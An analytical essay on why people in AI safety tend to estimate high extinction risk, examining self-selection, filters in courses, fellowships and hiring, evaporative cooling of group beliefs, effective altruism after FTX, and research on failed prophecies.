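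The correlation could also have come from who replied to Field's email. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond and sceptics less likely. If experts who knew the concepts and rejected them tended to ignore the survey, the knowledgeable respondents would be more worried than knowledgeable experts in general. Field's averages for the safety researchers probably come from just seven people, since they are all multiples of one seventh. But even a few people who know the vocabulary and worry a great deal can account for much of a correlation as small as −0.23.

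The survey included an experiment that could show cause and effect. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four readings: a summary of the worries about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that avoided the subject of existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field could not show that any of them had an effect. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text, so the experiment would have missed a modest effect. Reading a short passage also gives people much less exposure to these ideas than the months of study that familiarity with them usually reflects.

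In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates also reports that, among the AI researchers interviewed, those who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were "weakly but fairly robustly" more sympathetic to the arguments. About half of those who had never heard of alignment still accepted the argument that AI systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. Gates had chosen most of these people at random, so a prior interest in the subject can't explain their reaction.

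### An evening at Harvard

The event that Kestin and Soares studied in March 2026 allows a rough comparison of the effects of choosing to listen and of listening. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, including the 89 in the matched group.

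By the end, 29 of these 89 people had chosen a higher probability band than before, six had chosen a lower one and 54 had chosen the same one. Kestin and Soares report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, but it rose that far only because they count each band at its midpoint and the middle answer moved up one band. The mean rose by 6.4 points, which is a better measure of how much the audience changed.

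People who knew less about the subject moved more. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.)

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Change in mean, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

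Of the ten self-described experts, two moved down and none moved up. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but two people are too few to establish a trend. The experts had probably already heard most of what Soares said. Slate Star Codex found a similar but weaker pattern. Concern rose by 0.8 points among readers who had known little about AI and by 0.5 among readers in general.

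Before the talk, the audience's mean was 34 points above that of the AI authors whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, more than five times the 6 points that the event added. With medians, the gap is only a little over twice the increase, because of the jump between bands. Self-selection does not account for all of the 34 points. The instruction to assume that AI companies are largely unimpeded excludes futures where governments stop them, which could have raised the answers considerably. The AI authors' mean varied by only five points between wordings, so a wording effect of 34 points would be surprising, but none of those wordings included such an instruction. AI researchers are also an odd baseline for the audience of a public book talk, most of whom were retired or worked outside universities.

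Another question avoids the problem of wording because public polls have used the same statement. Before the talk, 93% of the matched group agreed that the world should give preventing extinction from AI the same priority as dangers like pandemics and nuclear war, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The event raised agreement to 96%. The audience began 23 points above the voters and rose by three, though it could have risen by only seven. Strong agreement, which had more room to rise, went from 73% to 85%. The polls were also two or three years old, and the public may have become more worried since.

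People who knew little about the arguments arrived with estimates much like everyone else's. In Trammell's model, people who have been through more rounds should believe more, but this audience showed no clear sign of that before the talk. The newcomers' high estimates can't owe much to long study, and a likely reason for them is that newcomers who spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already find the title plausible. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and the hour of discussion may have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand.

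If the 40 people who answered only before the talk had kept their estimates, the average rise across everyone who answered beforehand would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4, and it would be smaller if some of them had become less worried. The study also had no control group that heard a different talk, and its two authors were the speaker and the moderator. Soares had co-written the book and had an interest in showing that the talk persuaded people. Anonymous polling limits how much this could have affected the answers, but the result would be more credible if an independent team repeated the study.

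Kestin and Soares didn't check whether the change lasted. In the Slate Star Codex experiment, about two-thirds of the effect remained after a month, and 51% of the researchers who answered Gates's follow-up five or six months later said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Someone who enters the field hears the arguments for far longer than one evening and also goes through fellowships, hiring and discussions with colleagues, so persuasion could add up to much more than 6 points over a career. It is unlikely to add 6 points each time, since the Harvard audience moved less the more it already knew.

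## Recruitment and hiring as filters on belief

People at the Harvard talk only had to turn up, but anyone who wants a job in AI safety also has to be chosen by other people, often several times: by a course's admissions staff, a careers adviser, a research mentor, a grant-maker and finally an employer. In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that such choices make organisations more uniform over time. People apply to places that seem to suit them (attraction), organisations hire the applicants who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit leave (attrition).

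### Evidence for Schneider's model

The best-known test, *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998), compared about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations and found that personality differed between organisations, and between industries, by more than chance would produce. Statistical significance doesn't show how large these differences were. With about 90 managers per organisation, the test would probably have been significant even if organisations accounted for only half a percent of the variation in personality.

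*Homogeneity of Personality in Occupations and Organizations* points out another weakness of these tests. They compare the averages of different organisations, whereas Schneider's model predicts that colleagues resemble each other. Two firms can have different averages even if each contains as wide a range of people as the general population, as happens under the graded rule for joining. The study measured agreement among colleagues directly, in 1,103 managers from 25 organisations and 17 occupations, and the results still generally supported the model. *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, by Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues, found similarity within occupations as well as within organisations in a sample of 6,582 people. This is relevant to AI safety because the field is more like an occupation than a single employer.

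Tests of single stages have found less support. In *Do People Make the Place?*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher offered people jobs at two organisations and recorded which offer they accepted. Of the needs measured, only the need for achievement differed between the two groups. A companion study of who stays, *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*, found no support for the idea that staff become more alike over time. So colleagues seem to resemble each other somewhat, but it is unclear which stage makes them alike. All of these studies measured personality, which recruiters have to guess at. An opinion about AI risk is much easier to filter on, because recruiters can ask about it on an application form.

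### Courses and career advice

Many people enter the field through a university discussion group or a free online course. The largest course provider is probably BlueDot Impact, which has trained about 12,000 people. Its main introduction takes 25 hours and covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* describes the intended participant as someone who doesn't think the people building AGI "have a serious plan for making it go well". BlueDot Impact rejects more than half of applicants. It looks for people who are already writing, building things or applying for roles, and it sends those who haven't yet thought seriously about the risks to a two-hour course first. It rejects about 75% of applicants to its course on governing the most advanced AI, mostly because they want to study something else.

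BlueDot doesn't require any particular p(doom), but someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to be acting on it already. Older figures suggest how this affects admissions. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) reported that BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants who had heard of an alignment course through LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a constant topic. It accepted 58% of those who came through the careers charity 80,000 Hours and only 14% of those who came from LinkedIn advertisements. Staff did not normally consider where an applicant had heard of the course. Jones thought the first two groups might have done better because they were more likely to share BlueDot's framing of AI safety and had thought about how they could contribute. They may also have been better applicants, since 30% of the LessWrong participants submitted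 a high-quality project at the end, well above the usual rate.

Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours, which offers free one-to-one advice, narrowed its main focus to helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. In *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, it asks for applicants who want to work on its list of pressing problems, "especially mitigating risks from AI". An automated system does the first round of screening, using criteria that staff developed from more than 20,000 applications they had reviewed by hand and more than 6,000 calls. The criteria probably reflect those reviewers' preferences.

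80,000 Hours writes in *Resources you can engage with before applying to advising* that applicants should also be open to the possibility of rapid AI progress, and that it is much more likely to accept those who explore its recommended articles and videos first. This makes Trammell's filter part of admissions, since someone who finds the first article weak will probably not read the rest.

### Fellowships

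MATS, a 12-week research fellowship in Berkeley and London, has published something close to a measurement of belief screening. MATS advises applicants to be familiar with models of AI risk, and puts "mission alignment" first among the qualities its mentors look for, although MATS's *Frequently asked questions* adds that they need no previous experience in AI safety. For the summer 2026 programme, 2,203 people applied and 804 reached the stage where mentors review applications. The mentors put 189 of them on their ranked lists, and 126 received offers, or 5.7% of all applicants, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

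The form asked applicants to put a list of AI risks in order. MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with the mentors' choices.

| Applicants, by score | Mean score | Share on a mentor's list |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
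| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Mentors chose applicants from the highest fifth four times as often as those from the lowest. The average score works out at about 69 for all applicants and 77 for those on the lists, a rise of a little under half a standard deviation. In the model population used earlier, a shift of that size in log-odds would raise the median p(doom) from 5% to about 9% if people's risk estimates followed their scores perfectly. They surely don't, since someone can rank an AI takeover as the worst risk and still give it a 1% chance, and a well-read applicant can guess which order MATS has in mind. With a correlation of 0.5, the median would rise to about 6.5%.

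The mentors may not have been choosing for belief. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that, after accounting for a composite score for research skill, technical ability and soft skills, the risk ranking improved predictions of the mentors' choices only slightly, and the improvement could be chance. Most of the difference arose before the mentors saw any applications, at stages that relied largely on the composite. The formula for hands-on research doesn't include the risk ranking, but it marks down research experience by 15% if it is adjacent to the mentors' topics and by 40% if it is distant. A good scientist who has never found AI safety worth working on therefore starts at a disadvantage, even if no reviewer cares about their views on extinction.

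References also filter on belief. MATS (2026) found that a reference from an AI safety organisation was the kind most strongly associated with selection, and people who doubt the risk are unlikely to have one. In autumn 2025, SPAR, another research programme, accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to between six and ten. People who think the problem is urgent are presumably more willing to apply to that many.

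Companies run fellowships too, and their stated requirements differ. Anthropic's advertisement for its 2026 programme lists being "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" first among the signs of a good fit, though it encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every criterion. Anthropic says more than 35% of past fellows have gone on to work at the company, so this screen also affects who gets hired. OpenAI (2026) prioritises research ability, technical judgement and execution in its safety fellowship, and its announcement doesn't list any view about catastrophe as a requirement. The fellowship's topics include privacy and ethics, which may attract people with different worries.

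### Grants and jobs

Grants for changing career come closest to requiring a belief in the risk. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* have paid out $5.3 million in 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. Applicants have to explain how their work could reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI or biological threats. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field, offers *Career development and transition funding* and gives preference to people who have "deeply engaged" with questions about global catastrophic risk or the long-term future. Few people who think the risk is small are likely to give up a salary to work on it, though they could still write a good application, since even a 2% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of work.

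Alexandra Souly, a past Coefficient Giving grant recipient, passed through several of these stages. Souly, a software engineer at Microsoft, took BlueDot's AGI Strategy course, came to see AI safety as urgent, and received a grant that helped pay for a master's degree. Souly then interned at a safety research centre and took a job at the UK AI Security Institute. By this account, the course changed Souly's mind, though Souly must already have been interested enough to apply. The stages can also share reviewers. For several weeks from May 2026, BlueDot and Coefficient Giving jointly assessed applications to Coefficient Giving's programme.

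Anthropic is more open than most employers about wanting people who share its aims. *Shape how AI meets the world* calls the company's mission "the final arbiter in our decisions", and interviewers ask candidates what motivates them or draws them to the work. Another company principle is that staff should keep both the unprecedented risks and benefits of AI in view, which a complete pessimist might find as hard as a sceptic would.

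Every Anthropic candidate also has a culture interview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that one applicant was asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Another wrote on the anonymous workplace site Blind that they had said they would not be happy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. The question tests what a person would give up for safety, and someone with a p(doom) of 2% could honestly pass. But accepting that loss is easier for someone who thinks the disaster it might prevent is likely.

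### How mild preferences multiply

In the graded model, each extra unit of log-odds doubles a person's chance of joining the field. Five stages with much weaker preferences can produce this effect if each raises the chance of getting through by 15% per unit, since 1.15⁵ is 2.01. At any one stage, someone who puts the risk at 50% would be about one and a half times as likely to get through as someone who puts it at 5%.

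Suppose 10,000 people start at each of those two levels, and each stage passes 45% of the worried group and 30% of the other. After one stage, 4,500 and 3,000 remain, a difference that an admissions officer would be unlikely to see as bias. After five stages, 185 and 24 remain, a ratio of nearly eight to one. People who decide not to apply also count as not passing, so a stage can favour the worried even when its reviewers are neutral.

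Selection changes the average p(doom) only if worried and unworried applicants succeed at different rates. A low acceptance rate has little effect by itself. If a fellowship takes 6% of applicants purely on coding ability, and coding ability is unrelated to belief, the average p(doom) stays the same.

Real stages are less independent than those in the example. If two programmes look for the same sign of commitment, the second has less to filter, because most people without it have already gone. MATS's figures show some of this effect. Across all applicants, those on a mentor's list had a higher risk-ranking score than those not on one in about 65% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Among applicants for hands-on research who had reached the mentors, the figure was 61%. Many people also skip stages. For example, an engineer who goes straight from another technology company to Anthropic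 has passed only one or two of these filters.

### Applicants' estimates before and after

None of these programmes appears to have published participants' risk estimates from before and after they took part. The programmes publish data on quality and careers instead. Jones counted attendance, projects and recommendations from discussion leaders, and in 2025 MATS asked alumni about jobs, publications, funding and what the fellowship had done for them.

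BlueDot Impact could easily collect such estimates. Its course outline includes a session on objections and another on the participant's own assessment of the situation, both after the unit on how AI could cause harm. Participants already have to form a view, so BlueDot would only need to add a record of the view they arrived with. Asking rejected applicants for their estimates too would help separate the effect of admissions from the effect of the teaching.

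### The case for hiring on mission, and its cost

Organisations have good reasons to care about employees' motives. When a safety researcher has no results after six months, a manager often can't tell whether the problem is hard or the researcher has made little effort, and people who care about the outcome need less supervision. Anthropic says that a shared mission builds trust and lets staff act together quickly. It may also make them harder to poach. Fortune (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "a lot fewer people from Anthropic" had accepted Meta's enormous pay offers than people from other companies. Amodei was praising his own staff, though, and they also had a financial reason to stay because Anthropic's shares might rise.

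Training programmes have a further reason to filter on commitment to AI safety, because a fellow who trains and then does unrelated work has used a place that someone else could have had. MATS's analysis mentions an internal memo by Chris Ackerman arguing for more aggressive filtering on this commitment.

The drawback of filtering on belief is that it excludes the people most likely to disagree. A researcher who thinks catastrophe is unlikely is well placed to notice when an experiment shows less danger than their colleagues have all concluded. Schneider worried about this in 1987, arguing that an organisation full of similar people may fail to see that its surroundings have changed.

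There is also little evidence that the screens find better workers. In Jones's data, 14% of BlueDot's highest-rated applicants submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the other participants, and a check of some rejected applicants suggested the course should have accepted them. MATS found that everything in its application forms explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later evaluations, depending on the year. It did not yet have these evaluations for the summer 2026 fellows, so nobody knows whether those who ranked the risks in the preferred order do better research.

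Employers could in principle get most of the benefit of selecting for commitment without screening out sceptics, by asking what candidates would do if the danger proved real rather than how likely they think it is. Anthropic's question about the share price is close to this. The earlier stages of hiring mostly rely on candidates' reading, references and previous work in the field. These are signs of belief as well as commitment, so the earlier stages probably remove more sceptics than the mission requires.

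### Pay, prestige and interesting work

High pay can weaken the filter on belief, since someone who thinks that talk of extinction is silly can still want a well-paid job at Anthropic. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, plus shares. Anthropic then had more than 2,500 employees and over 500 open positions, including about 90 in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. The Next Web also lists computing power, influence, status and the freedom to work in one's own way as attractions. The Anthropic fellowship has also widened. In September 2026, USC Viterbi (2026) listed tracks in reinforcement learning and machine-learning systems performance, and the requirements were strong Python and an interest in the company's mission.

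In the model, members who join under the graded rule have a mean p(doom) of about 26%, compared with 10% in the population they came from. If half of an organisation's staff came through that filter and the other half joined for reasons unrelated to belief, the mean would be 18%. An AI company that hires widely should therefore have a lower mean than a small safety charity that pays modestly, even if both prefer worried candidates.

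Employers can respond by screening harder. Axios reports that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, and two former employees said that the question about the share price had not always been part of the interview. But candidates have been describing the question on Blind since 2025, and some applicants pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Anthropic learns less from asking the question as more applicants find out which answer it hopes to hear.

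## Evaporative cooling: what happens when doubters leave

Employers and fellowships decide who enters the field, but a group's average belief also depends on who leaves. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007) popularized the idea that a group's beliefs can harden because its doubters leave. The essay is about cults and internet forums rather than AI, though Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares.

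The essay tries to explain why some cults believe more strongly after a prophecy fails or a founder turns out to have behaved badly. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance. People who have given away their property for a belief can't bear to admit they were wrong, so each of them becomes more fanatical. Yudkowsky suggests another cause, which is that the group changes because some members leave.

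The name comes from a way of cooling atoms. Physicists trap a cloud of hot atoms behind an energy barrier a little higher than the atoms' average energy. The atoms collide, and occasionally one gains enough energy to escape. It takes much more than the average energy with it, so the average for the rest falls. In the analogy, high energy stands for doubt, and a colder group is more fanatical. Collisions keep the process going by producing new fast atoms, as changes of mind produce new doubters. If nobody in a group changes their mind, the process stops once the existing doubters have left.

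### Arithmetic and psychology

Yudkowsky's argument has two steps. After a shock, the relatively sceptical members leave first, which raises the group's average commitment. Those who remain then hear fewer objections, encourage each other and suppress dissent, and may become more extreme as individuals. If the sceptics do leave first, the rise in the average follows arithmetically. The second step is a psychological claim that could be false even if the first is true.

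Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 25 give a p(doom) of 2%, 50 give 20% and 25 give 60%.

| Who leaves | People remaining | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 25.5% | 20% | 21 points |
| 15 of the lowest | 85 | 29.6% | 20% | 20 points |
| 15 of the lowest and 15 of the highest | 70 | 23.1% | 20% | 16 points |

Losing 15 sceptics raises the mean by about four points. If 15 of the most worried people leave too, the mean falls below where it started, because their 60% estimates are further from it than the sceptics' 2% estimates. Eleven such departures would have been enough to cancel the rise. The median stays at 20% throughout, so a survey that reported only medians would show none of these changes. Averaging log-odds instead gives the equivalent of 17% at the start, 24% after the sceptics leave and 18% at the end, slightly above the start.

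In the second step, the group's mean rises further only if discussion pushes people past the average of their starting views. If the 85 people left after the sceptics' departure talk until they all agree on their average, they settle at 29.6%, whereas the original 100 would have settled at 25.5%. The people who began at 20% end up more worried than they would have been with the sceptics in the room, but the group's mean stays the same. Yudkowsky thinks discussion may push people past the average and compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, though he admits in a footnote that it has no parallel in thermodynamics. His essay gives no measurements for this step.

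### The examples, and the advice to tolerate dissent

Its evidence for the first step is anecdotal. The main example is the Objectivists, followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, though it also mentions a UFO group in which one member walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land. When Rand's long affair with Nathaniel Branden came to light, a substantial fraction of the Objectivists followed Branden towards a version of the philosophy less tied to Rand. Those who stayed were the strongest believers, and perhaps some undecided people who from then on heard only one side. Yudkowsky thinks this may be why the Ayn Rand Institute has a reputation for being more fanatical than the original circle. But nobody measured fanaticism before or after the split, which was partly about loyalty to a person, so someone could have fully believed the philosophy and still left in disgust at Rand's conduct.

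The other example is a mailing list for transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human limits. A few members who called themselves social democrats insulted every libertarian on the list. Most of the libertarians left, most of the others stopped posting, and the list moved well to the left. Here one faction drove out another, which is different from moderates losing faith after a shock. Because some members stayed but stopped posting, a reader of the posts would have overestimated how far the membership had moved.

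A study of a doxxing site, where users publish other people's private details, is better evidence because the researchers tracked users. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, cited in *Jointly modelling the evolution of social structure and language in online communities* (2024), found that an attempt to force the site offline mostly affected casual users rather than the core. The new users it attracted were also more toxic when they joined than earlier arrivals had been. Exit and entry therefore both seem to have made the community more extreme, although casual users aren't necessarily moderate.

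Yudkowsky advises waiting until well after an expulsion seems justified, since removing one outlier shifts the group and makes somebody else the outlier. The group of 100 shows how one round of departures can cause another. Suppose that anyone more than 13 points below the mean leaves. The 25 people at 2% go first, and the mean rises to 33.3%. The 50 people at 20%, who were only 5.5 points below the old mean, are 13.3 points below the new one, so they leave too, and only the 25 people at 60% remain. With a limit of 14 points, the process would have stopped after the first round.

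Yudkowsky acknowledges that tolerance has a drawback, citing the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's view that a science makes real progress only once its members stop having to explain themselves to outsiders. He would exclude spam and uninformed contributors from a technical list, but keep an articulate critic who disagrees with everything, because milder dissenters then stand out less. He adds that this theory of moderation may not have served him very well.

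### When departures change the average

Cooling happens only if leaving depends on belief. If the same fraction of people at each level of belief, such as a fifth, leave for better pay, the mean stays at 25.5%.

Evaporative cooling also requires that new doubters don't replace those who leave. Newcomers who resemble the original group barely lower the mean. If 15 people with a mean of 25.5% take the doubters' places, the group's mean falls only from 29.6% to 29.0%. To restore the original mean, the newcomers would need to average 2%, and AI safety courses and fellowships attract few such people.

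How members choose newcomers can make this worse. *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2016) models a group whose members have opinions between 0 and 1. Two random candidates apply at each step, and every member votes for the one closer to their own view. If a simple majority decides, the group's opinions end up centred on 0.5. If the vote has to be unanimous, the group admits only people nearer and nearer to the extremes. When members' opinions run from 0.1 to 0.9, they can all prefer the same candidate only if both candidates are near the same end, so nobody between 0.2 and 0.8 can get in. The group can still add people at both ends, so its average need not move. A hiring committee that needs everyone's agreement might therefore make its group more divided rather than more uniform, at least if its members always vote for people like themselves.

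Finally, leaving has to be easy enough for doubters but not for everyone. If doubters would lose their income and friends by leaving, they stay, and either keep quiet or press for change from inside, which the economist Albert Hirschman called voice. If leaving is very easy, people go for minor reasons such as a long commute, and belief has less to do with who goes. According to the blog essay *A fanatic is a person who cannot change their mind*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds that polarization is more likely when leaving is easy, because moderates go. In *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019), Sunstein also puts Yudkowsky's two steps in the opposite order. Discussion first moves the group towards an extreme, and people who dislike the direction then leave.

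### Hardin and Iannaccone

Before the essay appeared, Hardin (2002), in *The Crippled Epistemology of Extremism*, had already offered an account of fanaticism in which doubters leave, though without the analogy to physics. As *A fanatic is a person who cannot change their mind* summarises it, people who always lose in ordinary politics may give up on it and join a like-minded group. Over time, even without a failed prophecy or scandal, the less committed drift away and the group becomes more attached to its particular beliefs.

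Hardin also suggests how the people who remain could become more extreme without being stupid. Most of what anyone knows comes from other people, and checking it takes effort. As the less committed leave, members get more of their information from fellow believers. If the group is also isolated, its members start to assume the worst about outsiders, which strengthens loyalty and makes their information even poorer. This explains Yudkowsky's second step more plausibly than mutual encouragement alone, but it fits AI safety only in part. Safety researchers can read the same papers as other AI researchers, and many work at companies alongside many people who do other work.

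In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone explains why a group might want its half-hearted members to leave. He treats religion as a good that members produce together, so each person gets more out of it when the others take part more. Members who enjoy the benefits but contribute little make it worse for everyone. A church usually can't measure enthusiasm, but it can demand a sacrifice that only committed people will accept, such as wearing unusual clothing or giving up alcohol.

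Suppose a congregation has 60 members who give ten hours a month and 40 who give one, for a total of 640 hours. It adopts a strict rule, after which 30 of the less active members leave and the other ten start giving ten hours. The remaining 70 members now give 700 hours, and the average has risen from 6.4 hours to ten. Iannaccone, quoted in Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008), writes that people must "participate fully or not at all", and that many of them end up better off.

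This filter selects for commitment, whereas Yudkowsky's selects for belief. It would keep a volunteer with a p(doom) of 5% who gives up every weekend and exclude a professor at 60% who never turns up. It also operates continuously, largely by affecting who joins, while Yudkowsky expects departures to cluster after a shock. Strictness can even slow the departure of doubters, because members who have invested heavily in a church lose that investment if they leave, as Everyday Sociology Blog points out. Someone who gave up a career to work on AI safety and later doubted the danger would be in a similar position.

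### What happens in models where people can leave

In simulations, the freedom to leave doesn't always make groups more extreme. *Opinion dynamics on a group structured adaptive network* (Gargiulo and Huet, 2009) simulates 5,000 people in 500 groups, each person starting with a random opinion between 0 and 1. At each step, a person is equally likely to talk to a contact or to compare their opinion with their group's average. If they talk and their opinions are close enough, both adopt the midpoint. If they compare and the average is too far from their own opinion, they move to another group where they know someone, preferring one with opinions similar to theirs. A single number, the tolerance, sets the maximum acceptable difference in both cases.

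In Gargiulo and Huet's model, everyone ends up agreeing near the middle when the tolerance is 0.3. Without moves between groups, some people stay at the extremes because nobody within reach has views close enough to theirs to influence them. Leaving helps these people find a group that can draw them back toward the middle.

With a tolerance of 0.1, most groups end up small and extreme, while a few large ones hold moderate views. The population still has as many opinion clusters as it would without groups, so people have mostly changed whom they associate with. People also leave in the opposite order to the one Yudkowsky describes. Every group starts with an average near 0.5, so people with extreme opinions feel out of place first. They gather in groups that lean slightly their way and pull those groups further, and the moderates there leave later. Whether moderates or people with extreme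 opinions leave first therefore depends on the group's starting average.

Nobody in that simulation can quit altogether. *Radicalisation* (Carvalho and Sacks, 2023) lets members leave, in a model that builds on Iannaccone's and runs over generations. An organisation decides how much time its members must give, aiming only to maximise participation over the long run. If it demands a lot, moderates leave and it shrinks. But the remaining members' children then meet only radicals inside it, and spend less time exposed to the schools and media that would have moderated them. The radicals' share of the wider community grows, and the organisation eventually becomes both larger and more extreme. This requires parents to care strongly about passing on their outlook and, in the basic version, usually a large enough share of radicals at the start. AI safety recruits adults rather than raising children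 in its beliefs, so the model applies only loosely, but it does show that a group can shrink before becoming larger and more radical.

*Spiral of Silence* (2025), a model of how moderation affects what people post online, doesn't let readers leave, in order to keep the mathematics simple. The paper predicts that if readers could leave, mainly the minority would, which would deepen the imbalance. This is a reasonable guess, but not a result of the model.

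### Effective altruism after FTX

The best-documented test case close to AI safety is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and has long supplied the field with money and recruits. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. A month later, freedomandutility (2022) argued in *EA is probably undergoing "Evaporative Cooling" right now* that the scandal was driving away the people who held the movement's beliefs least strongly, and that those who remained would be worse at noticing mistakes. freedomandutility proposed recruiting more moderately engaged members, who might be better critics.

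In one reply, lastmistborn argued that the people most likely to leave were instead those who cared deeply about transparency and evidence and thought the movement's leading institutions had betrayed both. These people would be leaving because they held the movement's beliefs strongly. Another commenter, Chris Leong, saw no shortage of criticism, since members had been criticising the movement almost non-stop.

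In the same month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 1,312 members about the crisis. They rated their satisfaction with the community 0.54 points lower, out of ten, than they remembered it being before the collapse, a drop of about a third of the standard deviation in *EA Survey 2022*. Satisfaction fell among both the most and the least engaged members. Only 25% said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's principles, while 58% said it had given them concerns about its central organisations. More engaged members were less worried about the principles but more worried about the organisations and their leaders, so the survey gives some support to each side of the argument.

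In the survey, members who prioritized long-term causes, including AI risk, were less concerned about the crisis than those who prioritized global poverty and mental health, who were also more inclined to stop associating themselves with the movement. If many of the second group left, the average member would be more worried about AI even though nobody had changed their mind. But Rethink Priorities measured attitudes, not departures, and notes that the people most affected may already have left without answering.

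A follow-up survey a year later reached 398 people, of whom 39% had become less engaged over the year and 29% more engaged. Among people who answered both surveys, satisfaction fell by about 0.4 points. They were more satisfied at both dates than respondents in general, perhaps because dissatisfied members had left or were less likely to agree to follow-up emails. They also remembered their satisfaction just after the collapse as 6.9, though they had reported 7.4 at the time. They may have been thinking of a later low point, but the discrepancy is almost as large as the fall in the first survey, which relied on respondents' memories of their earlier satisfaction.

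By 2024, members' stated intention to stay hardly varied with the priority they gave to AI risk. This counts against continued evaporative cooling on AI risk, though people who had already left could not answer. None of these surveys compared the beliefs that people who left and people who stayed had held before the collapse, so freedomandutility's claim remains plausible but untested.

Any effect may also have faded as new people joined. The Centre for Effective Altruism reports that engagement with its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in the first year of its new strategy. If growth continues at that rate, the average belief will soon depend more on newcomers' views than on who left after FTX.

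## What happens to groups after a failed prophecy

Yudkowsky's essay tries to explain why some cults believe more strongly after a prophecy fails. The best-known evidence for this is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a group near Chicago that expected flying saucers to rescue it from a flood. The book helped launch Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. Archival research from 2025 suggests the book's account of the group is largely wrong, and studies of other groups have mostly failed to find the same reaction.

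### The flood of December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, believed that beings from space sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and saucers would collect her followers the day before. Festinger, Riecken, Schachter and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to be believers. No saucer came. Early on the 21st, Martin reported a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had turned away most reporters now contacted the press themselves.

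The three psychologists had predicted something like this. In their theory, people who can't bear to admit they were wrong look for explanations that rescue the belief and for new converts, whose agreement makes it feel more credible. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, list the five conditions under which Festinger and his co-authors expected stronger conviction and more recruiting:

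1. Members hold the belief with deep conviction.
2. They have acted on it in ways that are hard to undo.
3. The prediction is specific enough for events to refute it clearly.
4. There is undeniable evidence that it was wrong.
5. Members have the support of fellow believers.

This theory is about how individuals change, whereas evaporative cooling changes a group through the departure of some members. The book described both. After the saucers failed to arrive at an earlier predicted time, one new follower went out for a drink with her boyfriend and never returned, and others left before the final deadline. If the group seemed more fervent afterwards, these departures could explain part of the change.

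### Kelly's archival study

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compared the book with UFO magazines of the time and with Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, including a recently unsealed box. The book's argument depends on a sharp increase in recruiting after the prophecy failed, but Kelly found that the group had already been seeking converts for months. In spring 1954 Martin's messages told her to spread the news. In September a magazine printed a warning from her chief follower, the physician Charles Laughead, which also announced a forthcoming book of her teachings. Festinger and his co-authors wrote that apparently nobody had published it.

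Riecken's notes from 18 December describe "a great deal of proselytizing". They are weaker evidence than they appear, because the saucers had already failed to arrive once when predicted, and the book treats outreach after any disappointment as support for the theory. Kelly objects that this lets the timeline shift to suit the data. The magazine letters and the messages from the spring don't have this problem.

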